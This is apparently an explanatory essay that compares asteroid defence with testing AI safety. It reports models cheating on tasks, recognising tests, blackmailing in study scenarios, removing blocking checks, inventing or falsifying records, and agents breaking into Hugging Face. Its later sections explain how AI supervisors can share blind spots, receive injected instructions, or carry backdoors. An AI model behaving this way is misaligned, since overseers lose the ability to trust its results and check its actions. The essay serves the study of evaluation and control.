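Cheating rates also differ widely among the newest models, which suggests that developers have some control over them. The security company Gray Swan gave models 25 scenarios in which they could cheat, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% of the time, while models from several other developers cheated 10% of the time or more. Even at the lowest rate, an agent with 125 such opportunities a day would cheat about once a day.

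Retraining is a form of selection, so it can go wrong in the same way. Christiano warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A low score on a cheating test could mean that a model has stopped cheating or that it has learned to recognise the test. One way to distinguish the two is to use Højmark and colleagues' method, in which researchers change what the model believes about its grader and check whether it still behaves honestly.

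## Whether defences can be tested before they are needed

DART's engineers tested deflection on Dimorphos, an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth. Their result still applies to dangerous asteroids, because those obey the same laws of motion. A dangerous asteroid may be heavier or more porous than Dimorphos, but being on course to hit Earth would not make it harder to deflect.

AI developers, too, need a stand-in that is safe to experiment on but behaves like a dangerous system. Today's models are the obvious candidates, since they are not capable enough to take over the world. Researchers also create "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to easily studied species such as fruit flies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes the AI versions as toy settings in which real models misbehave, so that researchers can try a remedy and measure whether it worked.

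However, the weakness that makes a system safe may also be why it behaves well. The employee in Carlsmith's example stays honest when a theft has a 50% chance of success and steals when the chance is 99%. Her employer could watch her for years at 50%, see no thefts, and have no evidence of what she would do at 99%. An AI agent with similar motives might leave its overseers alone only while it expected to lose a conflict with them.

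### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour if the model can tell that it is a test. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will measure a cheating rate of

(1 − 0.9) × 10% = 1%

If the next version recognises 99% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%. The makers could report a tenfold improvement even though nothing had changed for users.

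In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it wrote that it was in a test. A chart that OpenAI published in December 2026 shows newer and more capable models recognising tests more often in every evaluation it covers, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*. The models notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look deliberately placed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next.

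Good results are harder to interpret when models can tell they are being tested. Among Anthropic's recent models, the larger ones do better in its automated audits, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower means less misbehaviour). But Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cautioned that growing awareness of tests complicates this trend, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

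Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's score. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they will be judged, which it calls metagaming, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Its experiments suggest that this depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. For instance, a model that treats an exercise as a test of ingenuity might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

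The models that scored better on the tests still tended to behave better in real use. Such a ranking helps a customer choose between two models, but a company deciding whether to release one needs to know how often it will misbehave, which a ranking does not show.

Developers have some ways to make models less likely to recognise a test. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and asks a new model to continue them. If the task involves tools, a second model simulates the tools' replies from a snapshot of the user's code, although a mistake in the simulation can still reveal the test. Researchers can also steer a model, which means altering its internal activity as it runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against recognising evaluations. Steering lets researchers check whether a model still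 behaves well when it is less inclined to think it is being tested.

### Training on the test

Developers can also spoil a test by training on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in three invented dilemmas, in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but this helped surprisingly little. The model did much better when the examples also included good reasons for resisting. The researchers then tried material in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI system only gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of training and how much text was used, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

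| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising people who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results, but the two models differed in a separate automated audit covering many other situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, whereas the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Anthropic had already seen the same problem in a product. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus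 4.5, which had the newer training.

A developer who trains an AI on a test for a fault may leave most of the fault in place while making the test unable to detect it. This is like adjusting a spacecraft until it can deflect the asteroid Dimorphos but no other.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked better because it taught the model how to reason about ethics as well as what to do. They tested this further with documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and with stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

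The researchers worked mainly with older or smaller models, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. They also acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful general account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because some kinds of training carry over to new situations much better than others. Developers learn which kinds do only by testing the model in situations its training did not cover.

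That is a reason to be cautious about another Anthropic result. In August 2026 the company described an AI system that searches the literature, proposes a training method, tries it and keeps what works. *Alignment sofort automatisiert* reports that the system improved models' scores on all ten kinds of misbehaviour it tackled. But the researchers measured each improvement on the benchmark for that kind of misbehaviour, and by the same standard Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score would have looked like a success.

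### Why theory may not fill the gap

Engineers can calculate roughly what it would take to deflect a 10-kilometre asteroid, without first having to experience an impact, because an asteroid's motion follows a few simple laws. An equally good theory of AI would make dangerous experiments unnecessary.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a theory would have to include. They illustrate their method with an example in which Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob replies that the rocket is pointing at the Moon now, but that the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A rough model could settle their disagreement, but only if it includes the Moon's motion.

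One paper examines the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. It breaks the usual argument for this claim into four steps and works out what a model must contain to test each one.

| Step in the argument | What a model must contain | Example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify exactly what they value | Ideas such as "human" and "harm" that are not ready-made labels | A game with two actions called "help" and "harm" |
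| A slightly wrong goal gives an agent reason to take the world apart for resources | Surroundings that an agent can modify or dismantle almost completely | A virtual conference centre made of inert parts |
| People would not survive this | An outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game, where at worst the captain dies |
| A powerful agent can get round any restriction | A way round, such as copying itself or manipulating others | A model of Earth built in Minecraft |

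Each requirement makes the model more complicated. To prove anything with it, experts would also have to find an agent's best strategy and show that no other is much better. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world, which meets every requirement in the table.

Informative experiments might require building more and more powerful AI, which would increase the risk of extinction if that risk is real. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to determine whether AI could cause human extinction.

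The paper takes no position on whether the claim is true. It concerns agents with unlimited ability to pursue a goal, which may be impossible to build, and it acknowledges that researchers could divide the question into parts that are easier to study. Researchers have already made progress on the last step in the table. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got around restrictions without threatening anyone's survival, and investigators learned a good deal from the incident.

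Results from separate tests are hard to combine into a model of the whole. Researchers who know that an agent can get past one company's security cannot infer how far it could get against the whole world. The lack of a good model is not evidence that AI is dangerous, because the same gap would exist if AI were safe.

### The case for learning by repetition

Asteroid defence has had only one full-scale test, whereas AI developers can run a model thousands of times in an afternoon. They can copy it, return it to an earlier state, change one sentence in its instructions and see how its behaviour changes. AISI's replays of the attack on the software developer worked this way.

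Some researchers think this will be enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment. He argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". According to Transformer, he reasons that AI has improved smoothly and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, likewise expects safeguards to improve step by step with the models. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Yudkowsky still doubts that developers have enough time to learn this way.

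Statisticians have a simple rule for how much a clean record proves. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of passing *n* trials in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For large *n*, this falls to about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, people can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, does not work for a single trial, so the first row of the table uses the exact formula.

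| Trials passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 950,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

By this measure, DART's single success proves almost nothing, and confidence in deflection comes mainly from the physics. AI developers can run as many trials as they are willing to pay for, but they have no comparable theory.

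The rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Three million conversations about recipes would reveal little about an agent that runs a power station. It also assumes the trials are independent, but copies of one model share all its faults. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase, a million runs without that phrase will not expose the fault.

OpenAI therefore also uses AI agents as auditors, which change a task, watch how the model reacts and adapt their next attempt. This method cannot measure how often a model fails, because the auditors seek out failures, but it can find faults that random testing would miss. OpenAI's auditors have caught models using other people's login details, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones.

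### The first case with far higher stakes

No AI agent has yet been in a position to take control of the world, so no trial has shown what one would do in that position. Simulating it helps only if the agent believes the simulation is real.

Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that a new model is treacherous, meaning that it will pass every test and turn on them only when it is sure to win. A trustworthy model would also pass every test, so even a million passes should leave their estimate at 1%.

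Suppose instead that a treacherous model would give itself away in one test out of 10,000. It would have about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 tests undetected. A clean record of that length would reduce the chance of treachery from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000.

Much of the disagreement about testing is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on dangerous tendencies appearing while the stakes are still low. The incidents of 2026 partly support him, because agents misbehaved openly and people found out. But those agents were mostly trying to get a high score or finish a task, and nobody knows whether a more capable agent with a hidden goal would be as careless. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought that most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved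 problem*).

Looking inside a model could help, because two models with identical test results may differ internally. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work, examined an open model called Qwen3-32B. In preliminary audits he estimated that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Many researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi judged the finding an important advance but saw no sign that a solution to alignment was close. Researchers would still need much more than a list of what each neuron does to predict what the whole network will do.

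The need for such methods is also growing. Investigators now learn much of what they know about a model's motives from its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves investigators less to read.

### A threat that grows while people study it

Hera reached Dimorphos four years after DART did. The asteroid's mass had not changed in the meantime, and knowing how to deflect it does not make other asteroids more dangerous. AI developers, by contrast, test systems that keep changing. According to OpenAI, evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next.

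AI systems now help to build their successors, so the models that safeguards must work on could advance faster. If a safeguard takes a year to develop and AI progress doubles in speed, the safeguard will have to work on models that people had expected to be two years away.

People disagree about how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, has cited the 26% as a reason to question its commitment to safety.

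*Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that the company's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year. METR attributed a considerable part of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own models. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version to keep it from competitors. METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

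Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes. DeepMind's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one unusually strong model to extra computing power and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

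The figures for human involvement are closer than they first appear. If people had a hand in 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes, AI handled about 12% without them, compared with the 26% of research work that Anthropic's Claude led under supervision. This comparison is loose because the figures measure different things in different kinds of work. The companies disagree more sharply about whether AI's help has sped up progress, which matters more to anyone who needs time to test a defence.

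### Limits that rise only with safeguards

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web, so the pace of development would depend on testing.

Such a limit needs a number that companies can compare. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested using how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The usual score, called the loss, is the average of

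−ln(*q*)

where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave the right token a probability of 40% every time would have a loss of about 0.92, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of about 0.69.

Small changes in a model's loss can go with large changes in ability. In passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki recalls that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and admits that OpenAI may not yet be testing for them.

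Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but found three drawbacks. One is that the loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
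| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily avoid the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

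The limit might still slow development. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that models anyone can download improve about half as fast when the quality of their text prediction stays the same as the best such models improve overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a cap on text prediction quality alone could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies forced to rely on other methods might also get better at them.

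Kaplan would add measures of what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for any model much more capable than the last. So far the company has committed only to a two-week trial, and a representative of CivAI called both the trial and the proposed law too weak. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers this a substantial delay, given that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

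Under any of these schemes, somebody has to decide what proves that safeguards are adequate. The evidence would come from tests that models may recognise as tests, run on weaker systems than those the limit is meant to hold back. Frequent limits would keep each new model close to the last one tested, so the old results would be more likely to apply. But it is hard to judge in advance how much a new model will differ from the last one. OpenAI, for example, learned what its model could do in mathematics only after building it.

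## When the defence is itself a danger

A country that can push a dangerous asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Writers on spaceflight noticed this problem, known as the deflection dilemma, decades before anyone moved an asteroid. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* (2024) traces it to Dandridge Cole, who described it in the early 1960s. Carl Sagan made it widely known in the 1990s.

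In 1994 Sagan and Ostro argued that deflectors built in advance could be more dangerous than the asteroids. Steering an asteroid into Earth is harder than steering one away, but they did not think it was vastly harder. An attacker would need a large asteroid that already passes close by. Of the roughly 100 asteroids then known to be at least a kilometre across, they expected only about one per century to come close enough. The best candidate was 1991 OA, which an attacker could send into Earth in 2070 with nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons, a little more than the largest bomb ever tested.

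An early estimate put the number of asteroids of this size at about 2,000. Once astronomers had catalogued nearly all of them to protect people from impacts, an attacker could use the same catalogue to choose from about 20 candidates per century, or one every five years. Later surveys put the total nearer 920, which at the same rate gives one every 11 years.

Sagan and Ostro had in mind religious fanatics, careless technicians and rulers like Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive. A ruler with only a few nuclear weapons had no known way to destroy civilisation except by diverting an asteroid towards Earth. Other countries might notice the explosions, but only if they were monitoring space hundreds of millions of kilometres away, and an attacker could set off the bombs behind the asteroid to avoid detection.

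### How rare misuse would have to be

Sagan and Ostro put the chance of an impact that disrupts civilisation at one in a few thousand per century, and in one place at 1 in 5,000. A deflector reduces the total danger only if

chance of misuse < chance of a natural impact × share of impacts it would stop

A perfect deflector would therefore be worth having only if the chance of misuse were below 1 in 5,000 per century, which is about once in 500,000 years. If ten countries owned deflectors, the limit for each country would be once in 5 million years. Sagan and Ostro thought the true rate of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the rate of impacts.

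The condition is much stricter now that surveys have found about 95% of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre. CU Boulder's *Avoiding Armageddon* (2023) reports that researchers projected the orbits of hundreds of large ones a thousand years ahead and found almost no chance of an impact in the coming century. If the undiscovered 5% carry 5% of the original risk, a deflector can now remove a risk of only about 1 in 100,000 per century.

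Keeping a deflector ready adds even less protection, because astronomers would find most threats early enough for people to build one afterwards. If they found a tenth of the remaining threats too late for that, a deflector on standby would remove a risk of only 1 in a million per century.

| What the deflector is for | Risk it could remove per century | Misuse must be rarer than | With ten owners, each must misuse it less than |
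|---|---|---|---|
| All large impacts, 1994 estimate | 1 in 5,000 | Once in 500,000 years | Once in 5 million years |
| Large asteroids still missing | 1 in 100,000 | Once in 10 million years | Once in 100 million years |
| Missing asteroids found too late to build a deflector | 1 in 1,000,000 | Once in 100 million years | Once in a billion years |

These limits apply to deflectors powerful enough to move very large asteroids, which DART was not. A spacecraft like DART would shift a 1-kilometre asteroid by only about 9 kilometres in ten years, so an attacker could use it only on an asteroid already on course to graze Earth. The calculation also leaves out smaller asteroids, most of which have not been found. A small impactor spacecraft could save a city from one of these, but it would be of little use to anyone trying to end civilisation.

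### Survey first, build later

Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to start searching at once. They supported Spaceguard, a $300 million plan for six telescopes that would find more than 95% of large asteroids within 30 years. Actual surveys took about that long to reach 95%. But Sagan and Ostro opposed building a deflector until astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth. They expected many decades of warning and thought later technology would be cheaper and safer.

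They also feared that the search might create pressure to build deflectors too soon. People would see maps crowded with tens of thousands of orbits and hear of thousands of near misses, and might demand protection from asteroids that were not going to hit. Astronomers now know of more than 43,000 near-Earth asteroids, but no country keeps a deflector ready.

### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

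Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises donors, thinks Sagan overstated the danger, partly because it is harder to make an asteroid hit Earth than to make it miss. If an asteroid were going to pass ten Earth radii from Earth's centre, an attacker would have to shift it by between 9 and 11 radii in the right direction, so the push would have to be accurate to about 10%. A defender facing an asteroid heading for Earth's centre could push it in almost any sideways direction, and any shift of much more than one radius would be enough.

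A single spacecraft impact would rarely steer an asteroid accurately enough for the attacker. Schäfer and colleagues studied a fictional asteroid for which uncertainty about mass alone made the effect of an impact uncertain by a factor of 3.5. The attacker could correct the path with more pushes, but each would take time and give other countries another chance to notice.

Defenders could then push the asteroid back. If half the time remained, they would need only about a fifth of the attacker's speed change, because they would have to move the asteroid one radius instead of ten. This answer to the dilemma requires defenders to have a deflector or enough time to build one, so it fits badly with Sagan and Ostro's advice to build none in advance, unless the attack takes many years.

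Asteroids are also slow weapons. The analysis cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could usually find a small asteroid with the force of a nuclear weapon. The asteroid would take months more to arrive, and by then the war might be over. A country with nuclear missiles would gain little from such a weapon, and a group that wanted to kill everyone could pursue a biological weapon far more cheaply.

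These are good reasons to think misuse is unlikely, but they don't show that it would happen less than once in 10 million years, as the calculation requires. No argument about human motives could show that. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. He suggests that nuclear explosions might be among the better deflection methods to develop, because they are too crude to aim an asteroid at a particular country. That would discourage a military from using them this way, but not somebody who wanted to destroy the whole world.

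### What waiting costs

Specialists at a 2025 planetary defence conference practised with much less warning than Sagan and Ostro had expected. NASA's *Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Exercise* (2025) uses the fictional asteroid, about 150 metres across, that Schäfer and colleagues studied. Astronomers first give it a 1.6% chance of hitting Earth, and a year later they are certain it will. A spacecraft flies past it in April 2028, 13 years before the impact.

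Even with 13 years, the schedule ESA published for the exercise had almost no slack. If governments chose a method that same month, they could launch an ion-beam spacecraft, which pushes an asteroid with its engine exhaust, in October 2029. Kinetic impactors could launch in July 2030 and a nuclear device in April 2031. The impactors had three months to spare and the other two methods had none. Each method had a later backup launch date, but delay might leave a nuclear device as the only option.

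Waiting could thus force people to use the kind of deflector that worried Sagan and Ostro most. Their advice still works for asteroids larger than a kilometre, because astronomers have catalogued nearly all of them and would probably have decades to prepare. For smaller asteroids, it is better to keep a few modest impactors ready, since these work best against asteroids that could destroy a city and an attacker would have the least use for them.

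### When a push moves the impact to another country

Deflecting an asteroid can accidentally put people in danger. As spacecraft push the asteroid, its predicted impact point moves across Earth's surface and eventually off the planet. If the push is too weak, the asteroid still hits Earth, but in a different place.

In the exercise, the asteroid was going to strike somewhere along a 470-kilometre line across Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It would affect about 500,000 people on average, and more than a million in the worst cases. Governments had to choose between pushing it north and pushing it south.

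| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People living along the path of the impact point | 80 to 120 million | 15 to 25 million |
| Distance the asteroid must move | Half as far | Twice as far |
| Kinetic impactors | Ruled out | Possible |
| If the push falls short | Impact on land, in a more populated region | Impact on land or in the Southern Ocean |

The southern route endangers fewer people but needs a stronger push, which is more likely to fall short. Governments could also aim for the Southern Ocean, which would not require moving the asteroid as far. NASA's simulation of an ocean impact produced waves too small to do much damage. But no mission has steered an asteroid that precisely.

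Either choice would put at risk people whom the asteroid had not threatened. Their governments might object, and any argument would delay a schedule with no time to spare.

### Nuclear deflection and the risk of war

Nuclear devices could save the world from a large asteroid found late, but preparing them might make nuclear war more likely. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019) compares these two effects. If other methods are available, only the largest and most imminent asteroids require nuclear devices, so the devices would very rarely be needed, but their benefit in those cases would be very large.

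The harm is harder to estimate. A deflection programme might give countries a reason to keep nuclear weapons they would otherwise dismantle. *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Baum directs, adds that using nuclear explosives in space might break treaties and weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons. But the conflict with disarmament would matter only once countries had far fewer nuclear weapons than they do today. It is also unclear whether having fewer would make the world safer, because nuclear weapons may prevent major wars as well as make them deadlier.

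An effect on the risk of war too small for anyone to measure could outweigh the entire benefit of asteroid defence. For example, if a nuclear war as destructive as a large impact has a 1% chance of happening per century, a programme that removes an asteroid risk of 1 in 100,000 but raises the chance of war to 1.001% would do no good overall. If it lowered the chance of war by the same amount, its benefit would double.

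According to GCRI's summary of the paper, Baum thinks nuclear deflection would probably increase the total risk, but has low confidence in this judgement. The search for asteroids has a more clearly helpful side effect. Astronomers can warn armed forces before an asteroid arrives, so that nobody mistakes the explosion for an attack. In 2018 an asteroid exploded over the Bering Sea with a force of 173 kilotons, and the US military assessed it as a possible nuclear event.

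### The same AI tool can find a flaw and exploit it

Many defences against AI use AI, and attackers can use much of the same technology. Software security is the clearest case so far. It matters for existential risk because a misaligned agent could exploit software flaws to copy itself, steal money or take over machinery.

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. The models can also write programs that exploit those flaws. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. NASA's DART asteroid-deflection test cost $330 million, which means far more people could afford to misuse this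 defence than an asteroid deflector.

Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The table compares the Atlantic Council's figures from June with the count Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| | June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
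| Reported flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not yet fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number still open tripled, because reports arrived faster than fixes.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower total of 217 fixes. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), these are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The figure of 629 is a better measure of repairs because it also includes flaws that maintainers fixed without the ledger showing it, although many users may not have installed the fixes. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its critique by advertising its own products.

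Neither figure covers companies that repair their own software privately. Organisations in Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those remain unfixed.

VulnCheck is right that the reports are a burden, because time spent on false alarms delays the repair of real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no real vulnerability and six described minor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

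The danger is that attackers will find the same flaws before maintainers fix them. Finding flaws does not by itself make software weaker, because they were already there. If attackers independently found 1% of a backlog of 4,458 open flaws each month, they would find about 45 in the first month. Anthropic now expects such rediscovery often enough to shorten its disclosure deadline. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

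A shorter deadline presses maintainers to act, but attackers can also learn from publication where to look. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more were doing so within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

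The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the balance is uncertain for AI in cybersecurity, since both sides can use an AI system that finds flaws quickly. They expect it to depend partly on who gets access to the best models, what research governments and companies fund, and what standards they set for AI tools.

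The need for reliability holds defenders back. A power company must be confident that an AI tool will not break its control system before letting the tool change anything. An attacker can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten and just keep trying. Attackers can also download capable models and run them on their own computers, where no company can monitor or stop what they do.

When Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole cyberattack by itself in the real world. The break-in at Hugging Face happened five months later.

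Figures for 2026 partly support both sides. Google's security researchers counted 10,740 newly disclosed flaws in August, twice as many as in January. Attackers had exploited only 1 in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year, according to Help Net Security. A July count by VulnCheck found that about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI had been exploited. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher said AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

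Even when only a small share of disclosed flaws is exploited, the number exploited can grow. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with 11 a month in 2025. If disclosures double while exploitation rises by two thirds, the share falls. Google's researchers think AI may be helping attackers turn published flaws into working attacks, but we cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the rise is due to AI.

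Anthropic responds by giving defenders the strongest tools first. CNA describes three levels of access for organisations and people Anthropic has vetted. The least restricted level is for a small group that tests power grids, flight systems and bank transfers, and the US government helps to vet its members. The defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have models of similar ability.

In the longer run, software defenders have an advantage that the asteroid search lacks, because a repaired flaw is gone for everyone who installs the repair, while a catalogued asteroid remains available to any future attacker. Programmers can also check new software before releasing it. Software could become much safer if people repaired flaws faster than they introduced new ones. In the open-source projects that Anthropic tracks, repairs are still falling behind reports of flaws.

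### AI systems that supervise AI systems

A company that runs thousands of agents cannot pay people to read everything the agents do, so it uses other AI systems to check them. Even METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the Hugging Face attack, in which that model had taken part.

Several supervisors are much better than one if their mistakes are independent, but the advantage is much smaller if they share a blind spot. The table compares these two cases, assuming each supervisor misses 10% of harmful actions. In the second case, all the supervisors miss the same 5% of harmful actions and make their other mistakes independently.

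| Number of supervisors | Missed if mistakes are unrelated | Missed if all share a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |

If supervisors all overlook the same 5% of an agent's harmful actions, even a hundred of them would miss that 5%. Copies of one model, or models trained on similar text with similar rewards, could easily share a blind spot like this. Two spacecraft sent to deflect an asteroid can also share a faulty part, but an agent, unlike an asteroid, might learn which actions its supervisors overlook.

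An agent can also try to influence its supervisor directly. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. A supervisor has to read what the agent writes, so the agent could hide instructions there. The agents at Hugging Face had already tried to fool a scorer by falsifying records.

People could corrupt a supervisor too. Somebody who interfered with its training might insert a hidden objective or a backdoor, which makes the system misbehave when it meets a particular signal. Researchers have trained AI systems to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has shown that an attacker could do this to a real product, and some experts expect ordinary security to prevent it. A supervisor with a backdoor could let through every agent that gave the signal.

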